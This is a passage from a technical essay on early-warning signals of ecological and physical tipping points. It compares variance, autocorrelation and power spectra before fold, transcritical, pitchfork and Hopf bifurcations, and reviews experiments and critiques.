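and the transcritical one becomes

u′ = −mu − u².

The fold and transcritical normal forms are both u′ = −ku − u², where u is the deviation from the stable equilibrium and k is the recovery rate. If the recovery rate and the noise are the same, the two systems fluctuate in exactly the same way until one escapes past the unstable equilibrium, so no statistic of those fluctuations can distinguish them. They differ only in how k and the position of the equilibrium change with the control parameter.

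The same is true of skewness, the asymmetry of the fluctuations, which Scheffer and colleagues discuss as another sign of a catastrophic bifurcation. Near a fold, the unstable equilibrium lies on one side of the stable one. The system returns more slowly from that side, so it spends more time there. The transcritical bifurcation also has an unstable equilibrium on one side, and Kuehn finds asymmetric fluctuations before both bifurcations. The fluctuations before a pitchfork remain symmetric.

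In the equation u′ = −ku − u², the stable equilibrium is at u = 0, the unstable one is at u = −k, and the recovery rate is k. The recovery rate therefore measures how large a push the system can withstand, which ecologists call its resilience. Scheffer and colleagues make this point with the equation x′ = γ(x − a)(x − b), where the recovery rate is γ times the distance between the two equilibria. They use it to explain slowing down before a catastrophic bifurcation, but note that its equilibria collide and exchange stability in a transcritical bifurcation. They say that in more realistic models the recovery rate still falls as the distance shrinks, often almost in proportion.

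In the subcritical pitchfork, the unstable equilibria are at a distance of √m from the stable one and the recovery rate is m, so the rate equals the square of the distance. Before a supercritical pitchfork or Hopf bifurcation, the normal form has no unstable state that approaches the stable one. Slow recovery there means that the effect of a push lasts longer, but the system still returns.

### Where the formulas stop working

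The derivation treats the system as linear, which requires the fluctuations to be small compared with the distance to the nearest unstable equilibrium. The noise in the example above is weak enough for this. At m = 0.01, the standard deviation before the transcritical bifurcation is 0.0007 and the distance is 0.01. Before the fold, they are 0.00016 and 0.2.

Kuehn's simulations use noise a thousand times stronger, s = 0.1. At this noise level, the standard deviation from the formula equals the distance to the unstable equilibrium at m ≈ 0.17 for the transcritical bifurcation, but not until m ≈ 0.007 for the fold. In these units, the linear theory therefore fails much earlier for the transcritical bifurcation.

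Noise of this strength can also push the system out of its stable state before the bifurcation. Kuehn estimated that these early escapes start when the noise strength is around √ε at a fold and ε^(3/4) at a transcritical or subcritical pitchfork, where ε is the speed at which the control parameter changes. With ε = 0.02, these thresholds are 0.14 and 0.05. Noise of 0.1 lies between them, so Kuehn expected few early escapes at the fold and more at the other two. In 1,000 simulated runs of each, the variance rose as predicted at first but departed from the prediction very close to the bifurcation.

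At a supercritical pitchfork the system cannot escape, but the variance remains finite because the cubic term limits it to about 0.48s at m = 0. With s = 0.0001, this is almost a hundred times the variance at m = 0.01, so the signal is large even though the formula no longer holds.

The formulas also assume that the strength of the noise is constant. Kuehn warns that a rising variance can fail as a signal when the noise depends on the state of the system. For example, a population declining towards a transcritical bifurcation may be subject to disturbances proportional to its size, with strength σ. If its mean size is m, its variance is σ²m/2, which shrinks to zero along with the population. (Kuehn plots a variance for this model that rises and falls, but his formula for the mean lacks the normalising constant.) The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) is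 σ/√(2m), which still rises, so it is the safer statistic for a shrinking population.

### Six models with the same noise

Kéfi and colleagues tested whether the signals are specific to catastrophic shifts. They ran ecological models with different transitions, adding noise and holding the control parameter fixed at each of a series of values. For each value, they calculated the standard deviation and lag-1 autocorrelation from 200 points of the simulated record.

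Four of the models describe pastures, three with different ceilings on plant growth and one where animals eat a fixed fraction of the plants. The fifth is the Rosenzweig–MacArthur model of a consumer and its resource. With the parameter values that Kéfi and colleagues list, its Hopf bifurcation occurs at a resource ceiling of K = 2.6. The recovery rate falls from 0.047 at K = 2 to 0.006 at K = 2.5.

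The pitchfork was the hardest to find in ecology, and Kéfi and colleagues call it very uncommon. They put it in an appendix, with the model

dV/dt = rV(1 − V/10)(V − 5) − 0.8V + 4.

The last term is immigration. It exactly equals the loss to grazing at V = 5, which makes the equation symmetric about that biomass. With w = V − 5, the equation becomes w′ = (2.5r − 0.8)w − 0.1rw³, which has a supercritical pitchfork bifurcation at r = 0.32.

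| Model | Transition | Leading eigenvalue (real part) | Variance and autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasture, ceiling 10 | Fold at c ≈ 2.60 | Reaches zero | Both rise steeply |
| Pasture, ceiling 5.2 | Cusp at c ≈ 1.54 | Almost reaches zero | Both rise steeply |
| Pasture, ceiling 2 | Smooth change, no bifurcation | Rises, but stays below zero | Both rise, less steeply |
| Pasture, fixed fraction eaten | Transcritical at c = 1 | Reaches zero | Both peak at the bifurcation |
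| Consumer and resource | Hopf at K = 2.6 | Reaches zero | Both peak at the bifurcation |
| Vegetation with immigration | Pitchfork at r = 0.32 | Reaches zero | Same pattern |

The pasture with a ceiling of 2 is the most difficult case for using these signals to warn of collapse. It has no bifurcation, but its recovery rate still falls from 1 without grazing to 0.5 at c = 1, then rises again. The variance therefore doubles although there is no threshold ahead. Kéfi and colleagues observe that the signals respond more sharply where the system is more sensitive to changing conditions. The doubling is indeed small compared with the twentyfold increase before the fold, but someone monitoring a single pasture would have no second system to compare it with.

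The simulations are cleaner than any field record. Kéfi and colleagues used the same sequence of random numbers at every value of the control parameter, so chance differences between records could not hide a trend, and they kept the strength of the noise constant. This design works well for testing whether the signals exist in principle, but it provides little evidence of how often an ecologist with one short record would detect them.

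### Water fleas, yeast and cyanobacteria

By the time Scheffer and colleagues wrote their review, controlled experiments with lasers and neurons had demonstrated slowing down at bifurcations. Experiments on living populations followed within three years and covered both a gentle transition and abrupt ones.

The gentle transition is the extinction of water fleas in Drake and Griffen's experiment, where only the underfed populations showed signs of slowing down. Because the experiment had replicates and controls, it is good evidence that slowing down can precede a transition without a catastrophic jump. The type of bifurcation is an inference, though. *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point* (Dai, Vorselen and colleagues, 2012) describes it as probably transcritical and points out that the experiment did not locate the tipping point directly.

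Dai and colleagues set out to do that for a fold, using budding yeast in a 2% sucrose solution. Yeast cells break down sucrose outside their walls, so each cell feeds partly on sugar that its neighbours have released. Growth per cell is about 40% faster at intermediate densities than at low ones. Every day the researchers moved a small fraction of each culture, for example 1 part in 750, into fresh medium. This dilution acts like a death rate, and they used it as the control parameter.

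They started cultures at many densities under eight dilution factors and followed them for several days. At a factor of 250, every culture reached a stable density. At factors between 500 and 1,600, dense cultures survived and sparse ones died out, and the critical density that separated them rose with the dilution factor. At higher factors, every culture collapsed. The stable and critical densities moved towards each other as dilution increased, as they do in a fold bifurcation.

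The researchers then tested resilience by exposing the cultures to 30 grams of salt per litre for one day. Cultures at low dilution factors recovered, while those at higher factors went extinct, although their density had also been stable before the shock.

To measure the early-warning signals, they followed at least 46 replicate cultures at each dilution factor for five days. As the dilution factor approached the fold, the standard deviation of the density more than doubled, and the coefficient of variation rose more than fourfold, partly because the average density fell. Both began to rise at a dilution factor of around 1,000, well before the fold. The autocorrelation time, which is the time a deviation takes to shrink to about 37% of its original size, rose from less than two days to more than a week.

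These numbers agree reasonably well with the linear formulas. In theory the autocorrelation time is 1/k, so a rise from two days to seven means k has fallen by a factor of 3.5. With constant noise, the standard deviation should grow by a factor of 1.9, close to what Dai and colleagues measured. Skewness showed no systematic trend, but their simulations suggested that the samples were too small to reveal one and that the asymmetry should even decrease in this system.

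The yeast experiment is the strongest demonstration of warning signals before a fold, because the researchers mapped the bifurcation and measured the signals in the same system. Its conditions are hard to reproduce elsewhere. The researchers kept the dilution factor constant in each culture and could pool dozens of replicates, whereas a fishery manager has one stock in changing conditions. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that time-series signals need long observations, which are often hard to get in the field.

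A second experiment used cyanobacteria, photosynthetic microbes that suffer in very bright light. In *Recovery rates reflect distance to a tipping point in a living system*, Veraart, Faassen and colleagues (2012) exposed a population to light that would make it collapse above a critical level. As that level came closer, the population recovered more slowly from small disturbances over a large range of conditions, and the autocorrelation of its natural fluctuations rose. Dai and colleagues object, as they did for the water fleas, that the experiment did not determine the tipping point directly. *Hysteresis in an experimental phytoplankton population* later found hysteresis between alternative stable states in cyanobacteria under light stress, which makes a fold more plausible.

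*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) reports a field experiment in which researchers gradually added top predators to a lake over three years and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals were evident in the altered lake more than a year before its food web completed the transition. The food web was already reorganising when these signals appeared, so they may not have preceded the start of the change.

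### What the view concedes

The generic signals indicate that a system has become more sensitive to disturbance, and supporters of the common warning do not present them as a forecast of collapse. Kéfi and colleagues distinguish predicting what will happen from predicting when, and say that the signals cannot be used for the first. Detecting greater sensitivity is still useful, since a drought or a salt shock that the system once survived may now do lasting harm. But the owner of a pasture cannot tell from a warning alone whether more sheep will mean somewhat less grass or almost none. Some abrupt shifts also occur without these signals, so their absence does not guarantee that a system is safe.

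Kéfi and colleagues ask whether it would be sensible to act on every warning as a precaution. They say the answer depends on how the cost of unnecessary measures compares with the cost of a collapse that nobody tried to prevent, both of which can be high. They cite an economic analysis in which the best shared use of an ecosystem lies very close to the threshold, where a small disturbance or a slight error in information is enough to cause a shift.

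Predicting when a transition will happen is hardly easier. According to Kéfi and colleagues, the available indicators change gradually and do not measure the distance to the transition, so they are meaningful only when compared with a baseline. Veraart and colleagues say that random fluctuations make it impossible to predict the date. They propose instead using the indicators to rank systems on a broad scale from resilient to fragile.

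If the control parameter and the recovery rate are both known, one could try to extrapolate to the point where the rate reaches zero, but the answer depends on the type of bifurcation. In the pasture with a fold, the recovery rate is 0.47 at a grazing rate of 2 and 0.19 at 2.5. Near a fold, the square of the recovery rate falls linearly, and extrapolating it puts the threshold at 2.60, which is correct. Near the other three bifurcations, the rate itself falls linearly. Someone who mistook the fold for one of these would put the threshold at 2.84, and the pasture would collapse well before the grazing rate reached that value.

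## The view that a warning means little until the type is known

Sceptics of the common warning argue that, without knowing the type of bifurcation, observers may see variance rise when no threshold lies ahead or stay steady when the system is not safe. They consider this a bigger problem than misjudging the distance to a bifurcation.

Boettiger and colleagues make this case with a Venn diagram of sudden shifts, bifurcations and critical slowing down. Most research concerns the centre, where all three overlap, and deals with folds. The table gives one example for each part of the diagram.

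| Case | Sudden shift | Bifurcation | Slowing down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast diluted towards its fold | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chaotic population under rising predation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Underfed water fleas dying out | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pasture with a low ceiling on plant growth | No | No | Yes |
| Lakes that floods switch between much and little floating weed | Yes | No | No |

In their review, Boettiger and colleagues conclude that observers must establish that a system has a fold before they use slowing down as a warning. Experimenters can do this in a flask, but Boettiger and colleagues consider it impractical in most natural systems, where they suggest relying on well-studied cases, such as lakes that receive too many nutrients, or fitting a simple fold model to past shifts. The condition is reasonable for forecasting a collapse but too strict for finding out only whether a system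 has become more sensitive, which is all that Kéfi and colleagues promise.

### Folds without a visible warning

In a system with several variables, recovery slows down in only one direction as a fold approaches. Suppose u is the deviation of one population from its equilibrium and v that of another, with

du = −2√m u dt + s₁ dW₁, dv = −v dt + s₂ dW₂,

where m is the distance to the fold. The variance of u is s₁²/(4√m) and that of v is s₂²/2. As m falls from 1 to 0.01, the variance of u rises tenfold and that of v does not change, so an observer who counts only the second population sees nothing. If s₁ is zero, the first population gives no warning either. Its recovery rate has fallen by 90%, but nothing pushes it away from equilibrium, so the slow return never shows.

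Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, found both kinds of silence in a model of juvenile prey J, adult prey A and predators P that eat only adults:

J′ = A − J/(1 + J²) − 0.05J

A′ = J/(1 + J²) − 0.1A − AP

P′ = AP − μP

The middle term in the first equation is maturation, which slows when juveniles are crowded. The control parameter is the predators' death rate μ. At μ ≈ 0.553 the system reaches a fold, where, according to the equations, predator density drops from roughly 0.80 to 0.10.

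Boerlijst and colleagues raised μ in small steps and added random variation to the death rates. When they disturbed only the juveniles, the coefficient of variation rose for juveniles but not for adults or predators. When they disturbed only the adults, none of the three populations gave a warning. There was also no warning when identical noise affected all three, as bad weather might, and the autocorrelations even fell. The predators, which were about to collapse, gave no warning in any trial.

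This follows from the equations, in which predators increase whenever A is above μ and decrease whenever it is below. A chance surplus of adults therefore produces extra predators, which push the adults below their usual number. By the time the predators are back to normal, the shortfall of adults has cancelled the surplus, and the missing births have cancelled the extra ones. The juveniles, whose recovery is the slow part of the system, therefore receive no lasting push. With shared noise, a higher juvenile death rate lowers J, while a higher predator death rate leaves more adults alive, and their births raise J. At the fold the two effects nearly cancel, leaving about 11% of the push that juvenile deaths alone would give.

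The result also held for noise with a longer memory and at the system's other fold. A more detailed model that tracks prey body size gave no warning in juvenile or adult prey either. Boerlijst and colleagues infer that such cases are not extremely rare, but leave open how common they are. They do not dispute that recovery slows down at every fold. The map by Boettiger and colleagues is therefore a little misleading, because it places these folds among bifurcations without slowing down, although recovery does slow down and only the visible effect is missing.

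A measurement gives no warning at all only if the slow direction cancels out of it exactly. If any trace remains, the variance must eventually grow, but this can happen very late. For example, if an index is made up of 10% of u and 90% of v, with equal noise in both, its variance rises by 5.5% as m falls from 1 to 0.01 and does not double until m is about 0.00004.

Defenders reply that observers should choose their variables better. Morr, Boers and Ashwin (2023), in *Internal noise interference to warnings of tipping points*, show that the one-variable theory holds for noisy systems with many variables if the observer uses suitable measurements. *Data-driven identification of reliable sensor species to predict regime shifts* proposes using the data to find the slowest direction, then monitoring the species that best reflects it. *Anticipating regime shifts by mixing early warning signals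 from different nodes* averages the variance over selected parts of a network, but notes that this average also rises before transcritical bifurcations. These methods help an observer who has been watching the wrong variable. If no noise pushes the system in the slow direction, however, the record contains no slow recovery, and someone has to disturb the system on purpose to see one.

### Collapse from a chaotic state

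Some populations fluctuate chaotically. They stay within certain limits but never settle at an equilibrium or into a repeating cycle, and tiny differences in their starting state grow until prediction becomes impossible. A crisis is a sudden change in the chaotic attractor, the set of states among which such a population fluctuates. For example, the attractor can disappear when the fluctuations first reach a level from which the population cannot return.

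A simple model has one generation per step:

x(next) = ax(1 − x).

At a = 4 the population wanders over the whole range from 0 to 1 without leaving it. For any larger a, it can exceed 1, and the formula then gives a negative number for the next generation, which means extinction. At a = 4.01 extinction takes about 30 generations on average. No recovery rate falls to zero beforehand, because small disturbances do not die out. At a = 4 they double each generation on average. The lag-1 autocorrelation there is exactly zero, so an observer who expects it to approach one before a transition would see no danger.

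The variance can even fall before a transition. Boettiger and colleagues describe a model by Schreiber in which prey grow fast enough for their numbers to be chaotic but reproduce poorly at low density. As predation increases towards the level that wipes them out, the variance of the prey falls while its autocorrelation rises, so the two standard signals conflict. In Hastings and Wysham's model of a three-species food chain spread over six patches, a small increase in environmental noise causes the top predator to die out. Neither the variance nor the skewness of any species changes beforehand.

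Borsboom, Waldorp and colleagues respond by looking for warning signs in the deterministic motion itself, including before a jump from one chaotic attractor to another and before extinction. Even if these signs prove reliable, they differ from slow recovery, so an observer would still need to know that the system is chaotic to choose them.

### False alarms without a threshold

The pasture with a low ceiling on growth gives a warning although no bifurcation lies ahead, but its recovery really does slow down. Troude, Lera and colleagues (2024), in *Illusions of Criticality*, describe a false alarm in which the recovery rate does not change at all. It occurs in systems with lopsided influences, where one part drives another strongly and receives little in return. Mathematicians call such systems non-normal. The smallest example has two variables:

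n′ = −αn + r/κ + noise

r′ = κn − αr + noise

Here κ measures how lopsided the pair is. The eigenvalues are −α + 1 and −α − 1 for any κ, so with α = 2 the recovery rate is 1. But if κ = 10 and a push moves n by 1, r climbs to 1.9 before the disturbance fades.

With independent noise of variance 2δ per unit of time in both variables, the formula that Troude and colleagues derive for the variance of r simplifies to

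(δ/α)[1 + (κ² + 1)/(2(α² − 1))].

For α = 2, it rises from 0.67δ at κ = 1 to 8.9δ at κ = 10, a thirteenfold increase at a fixed distance from any bifurcation. Troude and colleagues also simulated systems approaching a fold, a transcritical and both kinds of pitchfork bifurcation, as well as a system in which only κ grew. In moving windows of 30 time units, the variance and the estimated recovery rate followed very similar trends in all of them. Even with κ constant, random pushes in the right direction set off bursts that look like the approach of a threshold. Troude and colleagues warn that this may have led researchers to misread some crises, and they test the idea on brain recordings from epileptic seizures.

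The imitation is weaker for autocorrelation than Troude and colleagues suggest. They measure persistence by how steeply the autocorrelation starts to fall at very short intervals, and by that measure it grows without limit as κ increases. But at a fixed interval of one time unit, with α = 2, the autocorrelation rises only from 0.29 at κ = 1 to 0.51 at κ = 10 and can never exceed 0.53. In a one-variable system, a thirteenfold rise in variance caused by slowing down would raise it from 0.29 to about 0.91. A defender of the signals can therefore require variance and autocorrelation to rise in the right proportion. This test works when the noise is steady and the record is long, but it may fail in a short record that contains a large burst. Troude and colleagues instead suggest estimating the driving direction n and checking whether movement along it precedes the large swings.

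### When the noise shrinks with the population

When the noise depends on the state, the variance formula s²/(2k) becomes g²/(2k), where g is the strength of the noise at the equilibrium. As a bifurcation approaches, the variance therefore grows only if g² shrinks more slowly than the recovery rate k. *The statistics of epidemic transitions* makes the same point about disease outbreaks.

*How stochasticity type influences leading indicators of critical transitions* (O'Regan and Burton, 2017) compared kinds of noise in the normal forms of the transcritical, fold and pitchfork bifurcations. Constant noise always made the variance rise, but environmental noise that acts through a particular rate, such as growth, could make it rise or fall.

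The pasture where animals eat a fixed fraction c of the plants shows how this happens. Its biomass is V = 10(1 − c) and its recovery rate is 1 − c, and both reach zero at the transcritical bifurcation at c = 1. Suppose good and bad weeks change plant growth, V(1 − V/10), by a random proportion of strength σ. The noise at the equilibrium is then g = 10σc(1 − c), and

variance = 100σ²c²(1 − c)²/(2(1 − c)) = 50σ²c²(1 − c).

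| Fraction eaten c | Variance ÷ σ² | Coefficient of variation ÷ σ | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.6 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| 0.50 | 6.3 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 0.67 | 7.4 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| 0.90 | 4.1 | 2.0 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 7.0 | 0.99 |

The variance rises until two thirds of the way to extinction and then falls, so someone who watched only the variance would think the danger had passed. It falls even though recovery keeps slowing, because so little grass remains that even a large relative fluctuation in its growth amounts to very little biomass.

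At a fold the population is usually still large, so this effect is weaker. In the pasture with a fold, the variance rises by a factor of about 6.5 between c = 1 and c = 2.6, even if the noise is proportional to biomass.

If successive pushes are independent, the other two columns of the table can help. The autocorrelation does not depend on the strength of the noise, as *Systematic analysis and optimization of early warning signals for critical transitions* sets out for several kinds of noise, and the coefficient of variation allows for the shrinking population. However, *Anticipating regime shifts in gene expression* (2015) found variance more reliable than autocorrelation in a model of a gene that activates itself. Variance predicted the shift under all three kinds of noise tested, while autocorrelation predicted it only when the noise was constant, not when it depended on the state or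 was correlated over time.

Other changes in the noise cause different errors. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down*, a study of financial crashes, includes the case of noise that strengthens until it pushes a system into another state. By the formulas above, the variance then rises while the autocorrelation stays flat, so a rule that requires both to rise gives no warning. *Early warning signs of critical transitions* (2023) explains that the linear theory gives no finite variance if very large shocks are common enough. Estimates of the variance then do not converge as the record gets longer.

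### Testing the types side by side

Dutta, Sharma and Abbott (2017), in *Robustness of early warning signals for catastrophic and non-catastrophic transitions*, tested how much the type matters when noise is proportional to the population and correlated over time, so that bad periods tend to continue. They took six of their seven cases from Kéfi and colleagues, with small changes. In most runs the control parameter drifted over 1,000 time units. For each model they tried about 400 combinations of noise strength and correlation, and counted how often each signal rose significantly.

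Variance and autocorrelation both rose consistently before the fold. Only autocorrelation rose consistently before the transcritical bifurcation, as one would expect if the noise shrinks with the population, and only variance did before the supercritical Hopf bifurcation. Each signal rose in half the cases or fewer before the pitchfork. Dutta and colleagues conclude that the signals work well for folds and that other transitions need other methods.

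With memoryless noise, however, both signals usually rose before all four bifurcations, as in Kéfi and colleagues' simulations, so much of the difference between types comes from the memory of the noise. But the signals also rose surprisingly often in a pasture model with a ceiling of 1.9, which has no transition. Recovery there speeds up over the range tested, from a rate of about 0.53 to 0.86, so slowing down cannot explain those rises.

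The study's design may explain part of the Hopf result. The control parameter is K, the ceiling on the resource, and it rises from 0.1. With the parameters used, the consumer first establishes itself at K = 1, through a transcritical bifurcation that also slows recovery, and the Hopf bifurcation follows at K = 2.6. The longest records therefore include an early episode of slow recovery, which makes a later rise in autocorrelation harder to detect.

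Dutta and colleagues also simulated a model by Schreiber and Rudolf in which juveniles and adults live in separate habitats and the population shifts suddenly without critical slowing down. Boettiger and colleagues report that variance falls before that shift, but in Dutta and colleagues' simulations both variance and autocorrelation rose. The rise appeared only in the longest records, so having more data made the result more misleading.

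The speed at which conditions worsen also affects the strength of the warning signals. Clements and Ozgul (2016), in *Rate of forcing and the forecastability of critical transitions*, simulated harvested populations heading for a fold or a transcritical bifurcation. They increased the harvesting rate at ten speeds, kept it at zero in an eleventh set of runs, and simulated 100 populations for each. Slower change gave stronger signals when they analysed the whole record up to the collapse, because the records were longer, but faster change gave stronger signals when they used only the last 240 or so points.

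The reversal occurs because a fixed-length record covers less of the approach to the threshold when harvesting rises slowly. In the fold model, the threshold lies near a harvesting rate of 25. At the fastest speed, 0.1 per time step, 240 steps cover almost the whole approach. At 0.01 per step, they cover less than a tenth of it, and recovery is already slow when the record begins. Clements and Ozgul consider the fixed length more relevant to existing populations, because their records are only as long as people have monitored them. A slowly deteriorating population may therefore show the least change in its recent record.

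Speed had a larger effect in the fold model. In the transcritical model it hardly affected the trend in the standard deviation, perhaps because the noise there is proportional to the population. Even when harvesting did not change, the short records produced a wide scatter of upward and downward trends. Clements and Ozgul suggest that knowing the type of bifurcation could help separate true signals from false ones.

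### Records that people chose because they ended in collapse

Researchers often test warning signals on historical records, such as those of abrupt past climate changes. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) argue that this is unsafe because people pick such records for their sudden shifts. The title refers to a mistake made in court. In a 1968 California case, a prosecution witness put the chance that a random person would match the culprit's description at less than one in 12 million. The court reversed the conviction because several innocent people in a large population might match.

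A shift that happens by chance corresponds to the innocent person. Such a shift may be very unlikely in any one system, but a long enough history of many systems will contain some. Boettiger and Hastings simulated these shifts in a population that goes extinct if it falls below a threshold density. They kept conditions constant, so the population never came closer to a bifurcation, but 266 runs still collapsed. Before these collapses, variance and autocorrelation tended to rise more than in the full set of runs, although all the runs followed the same equations.

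A population that collapses by chance can reach the threshold only through a quick run of steps in the same direction, because the further it strays from its equilibrium, the more strongly it tends to return. Consecutive values in such a run are similar, which raises the autocorrelation, and they lie far from the average, which raises the variance.

Drake replied that this pattern could then be used to forecast chance collapses, which researchers had thought impossible. Boettiger and Hastings (2013), in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, tested the idea on a system with only one stable state, so it could not switch to another. They selected the runs that strayed at least 4 units from equilibrium, about 3.6 standard deviations, and found the same rise in both signals. The pattern accompanies any large excursion, whether or not a collapse follows. It also appears only once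 the excursion is under way, which leaves little time to act. In Dutta and colleagues' simulations, the signals generally did not rise before chance switches between states.

This objection is about how researchers choose their evidence, so it does not apply to experiments that follow every replicate, whether or not it collapses. The tests on water fleas, yeast and cyanobacteria did this, and Boettiger and Hastings say that such studies avoid the error. The objection is strongest against evidence from the distant past. Ditlevsen and Johnsen, whose work Boettiger and colleagues discuss, examined 25 abrupt climate changes during the last glacial period. They found no slowing down and attributed the changes to chance, though a later analysis disagreed.

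Boettiger and Hastings also tried a stricter test on the 266 collapses. They fitted a model of a system drifting towards a fold and estimated the speed of the drift, rather than looking for any rise in variance. None of the estimates differed from zero, so the fit raised no false alarm, although they caution that the method is not immune to the bias. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) recommends working out, for each set of data, how many false alarms an observer must accept to catch a given share of real transitions. It finds that reliable detection from variance or autocorrelation can be difficult even when the system is approaching a fold. Fitting a model uses the data more efficiently, but the observer has to choose the type of bifurcation first.

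## Telling a Hopf bifurcation from the others by its oscillations

A third view holds that the record often reveals which type of bifurcation lies ahead, and that the Hopf bifurcation is the easiest case. Before a fold, transcritical or pitchfork bifurcation, the slowest-fading disturbance shrinks without changing sign. Before a Hopf bifurcation, the leading eigenvalues are complex, so a disturbance oscillates around the equilibrium as it fades. Noise keeps setting off new oscillations, so the record can show the rhythm of the coming cycle while the equilibrium is still stable.

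### Why the autocorrelation can stay flat or fall

Close to its equilibrium, the Hopf normal form describes a rotation combined with gradual shrinking. Let u and v be the deviations of the two variables, m the distance from the bifurcation (which here is also the recovery rate), and w the speed of rotation in radians per unit of time. With white noise of strength s in both variables,

du = (−mu − wv) dt + s dW₁

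dv = (wu − mv) dt + s dW₂

Without noise, a deviation (u₀, v₀) turns through the angle wt during a time t, while its length shrinks by a factor of e^(−mt). The first variable is then

u(t) = e^(−mt)(u₀ cos wt − v₀ sin wt).

To find the autocorrelation, multiply this by u₀ and take the average. The noise is equally strong in both variables and the rotation favours neither, so u₀ and v₀ are uncorrelated and the sine term averages to zero. Later pushes have nothing to do with u₀ and average out too. Dividing by the variance of u leaves

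autocorrelation = e^(−mt) cos wt.

(If the noise is stronger in one variable than in the other, a sine term remains, but its weight shrinks to zero as m does.)

The variance does not depend on w, because rotation does not change u² + v². Shrinking removes 2m(u² + v²) dt from this sum, and the pushes add 2s² dt on average. These balance when each variable has variance s²/(2m). This variance grows without limit as m approaches zero, just as it does before the other bifurcations.

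For measurements one time unit apart, the lag-1 autocorrelation is e^(−m) cos w:

| Frequency w | Measurements per cycle | m = 1 | m = 0.1 | m = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 63 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| π/3 | 6 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| π/2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| π | 2 | −0.37 | −0.90 | −0.99 |

In every row the variance rises a hundredfold from left to right. At w = 0.1 the autocorrelation rises too, much as it does before a fold. At w = π/2 successive measurements are a quarter of a cycle apart, and the autocorrelation stays at zero however close the bifurcation is. At w = π they are half a cycle apart, and the autocorrelation drops towards −1. An observer who requires variance and autocorrelation to rise together would dismiss the last two cases as false alarms.

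Bury, Bauch and Anand (2020), in *Detecting and distinguishing tipping points using spectral early warning signals*, use this formula to explain why some researchers had found that autocorrelation rises before Hopf bifurcations and others had found that it falls. Those who found a rise had used intervals much shorter than the period of the oscillations. Bury and colleagues recommend calculating the autocorrelation at several intervals.

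In a combustion experiment with a small w, Radhakrishnan, Kumar and colleagues (2026, *Early warning signals for primary and secondary bifurcation to oscillatory instabilities*) measured the pressure in a ring-shaped burner 10,000 times a second as they made the fuel mixture richer. The burner began to oscillate at about 220 cycles per second, or about 45 measurements per cycle. The lag-1 autocorrelation was about 0.8 in safe operation and climbed to nearly 1. The formula predicts that if they had kept only every 23rd measurement, the autocorrelation would have fallen towards −1.

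### Peaks in the power spectrum

The power spectrum avoids the choice of interval. It splits a record into waves of different frequencies and gives the contribution of each to the variance. Before a fold, transcritical or pitchfork bifurcation with recovery rate k, the power at frequency f is

s²/(2π(f² + k²)).

Before a Hopf bifurcation it is

(s²/4π)[1/((f − w)² + m²) + 1/((f + w)² + m²)].

The first curve peaks at zero frequency, with a height of s²/(2πk²), and falls to half that height at f = k. As recovery slows, the peak grows and narrows, so slow fluctuations dominate. The second curve behaves the same way around f = w, where its height is about s²/(4πm²) when m is small. Halving the recovery rate doubles the variance but quadruples the height of the peak, whichever type of bifurcation is approaching.

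Bury and colleagues state this as the effect of halving the distance to the bifurcation. For a fold, that holds only if distance is measured by the eigenvalue. If it is measured by the control parameter, k is 2√m, so halving m multiplies the variance by about 1.4 and the peak by 2.

A slow oscillation can go undetected for a long time. If w is less than about 0.58m, the two terms of the Hopf formula merge into a single hump at zero frequency, and the spectrum looks like that of a system approaching a fold. With w = 0.5, for example, a separate peak appears only once m has dropped below 0.87.

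Physicists studied such peaks well before ecologists took up early-warning signals. In 1985 Kurt Wiesenfeld worked out how noise alters the spectrum before a periodic motion loses its stability, and called the resulting peaks noisy precursors. That year he and Carson Jeffries looked for them by applying a periodic voltage to a p-n junction, the boundary between two kinds of semiconductor in a diode. When they added noise, new peaks appeared in the spectrum and became more prominent as an instability approached.

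Juel, Darbyshire and Mullin (1997), in *The effect of noise on pitchfork and Hopf bifurcations*, studied the precursors of a Hopf bifurcation from an equilibrium. Their electronic circuit goes from rest to a steady oscillation of about 150 cycles per second. They added noise and recorded the circuit at several values of the control parameter, up to 99.8% of the critical value. Even before the bifurcation, the circuit oscillated at the frequency of the later steady oscillation, in irregular bursts that grew larger and longer as the threshold approached. The linear theory accounts for both time scales, since w sets the frequency within a burst and 1/m sets how long the burst lasts. Simulations of the normal form showed the same pattern.

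In the noisy circuit, the spectral peak grew smoothly through the threshold, with no sudden rise there, so it is hard to locate the bifurcation exactly from this precursor. Juel and colleagues estimated its position in several ways, and the results ranged from 0.32% below the noise-free value to 0.43% above it.

### A test on a model population and on living cultures

Bury and colleagues compute two statistics from the spectrum. The height of its largest peak indicates how close a bifurcation is. To identify the type, they fit three curves to the measured spectrum: the two formulas above and a flat line, which represents noise that is uncorrelated over time. They score each curve with the Akaike information criterion, which measures fit with a penalty for each adjustable parameter, and convert the scores into weights that add up to one.

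They first tried this on the Ricker model, which has one generation per step:

N(next) = N e^(r(1 − N/K) + noise) − FN²/(N² + h²).

Raising the harvesting rate F leads to a fold at F = 2.36, while raising the growth rate r leads to a flip bifurcation at r = 2, where the population begins to alternate between high and low generations. A flip occurs in models that move in steps and corresponds to w = π, a cycle of two steps. In 500-step simulations, the correct curve had the largest weight by step 300 in 98 of 100 runs for each bifurcation. At step 300, the fold was about 137 steps away and the flip about 117.

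The weights describe the population's current fluctuations, which may differ from those at the bifurcation. Without harvesting, the model multiplies a small deviation by 1 − r in each generation. While r is below 1, this factor is positive, so deviations fade without changing sign and the spectrum peaks at zero frequency, as it does before a fold. The simulations began at r = 0.5 and passed r = 1 at about step 139. Before then, the test would have given an observer no reason to expect a flip.

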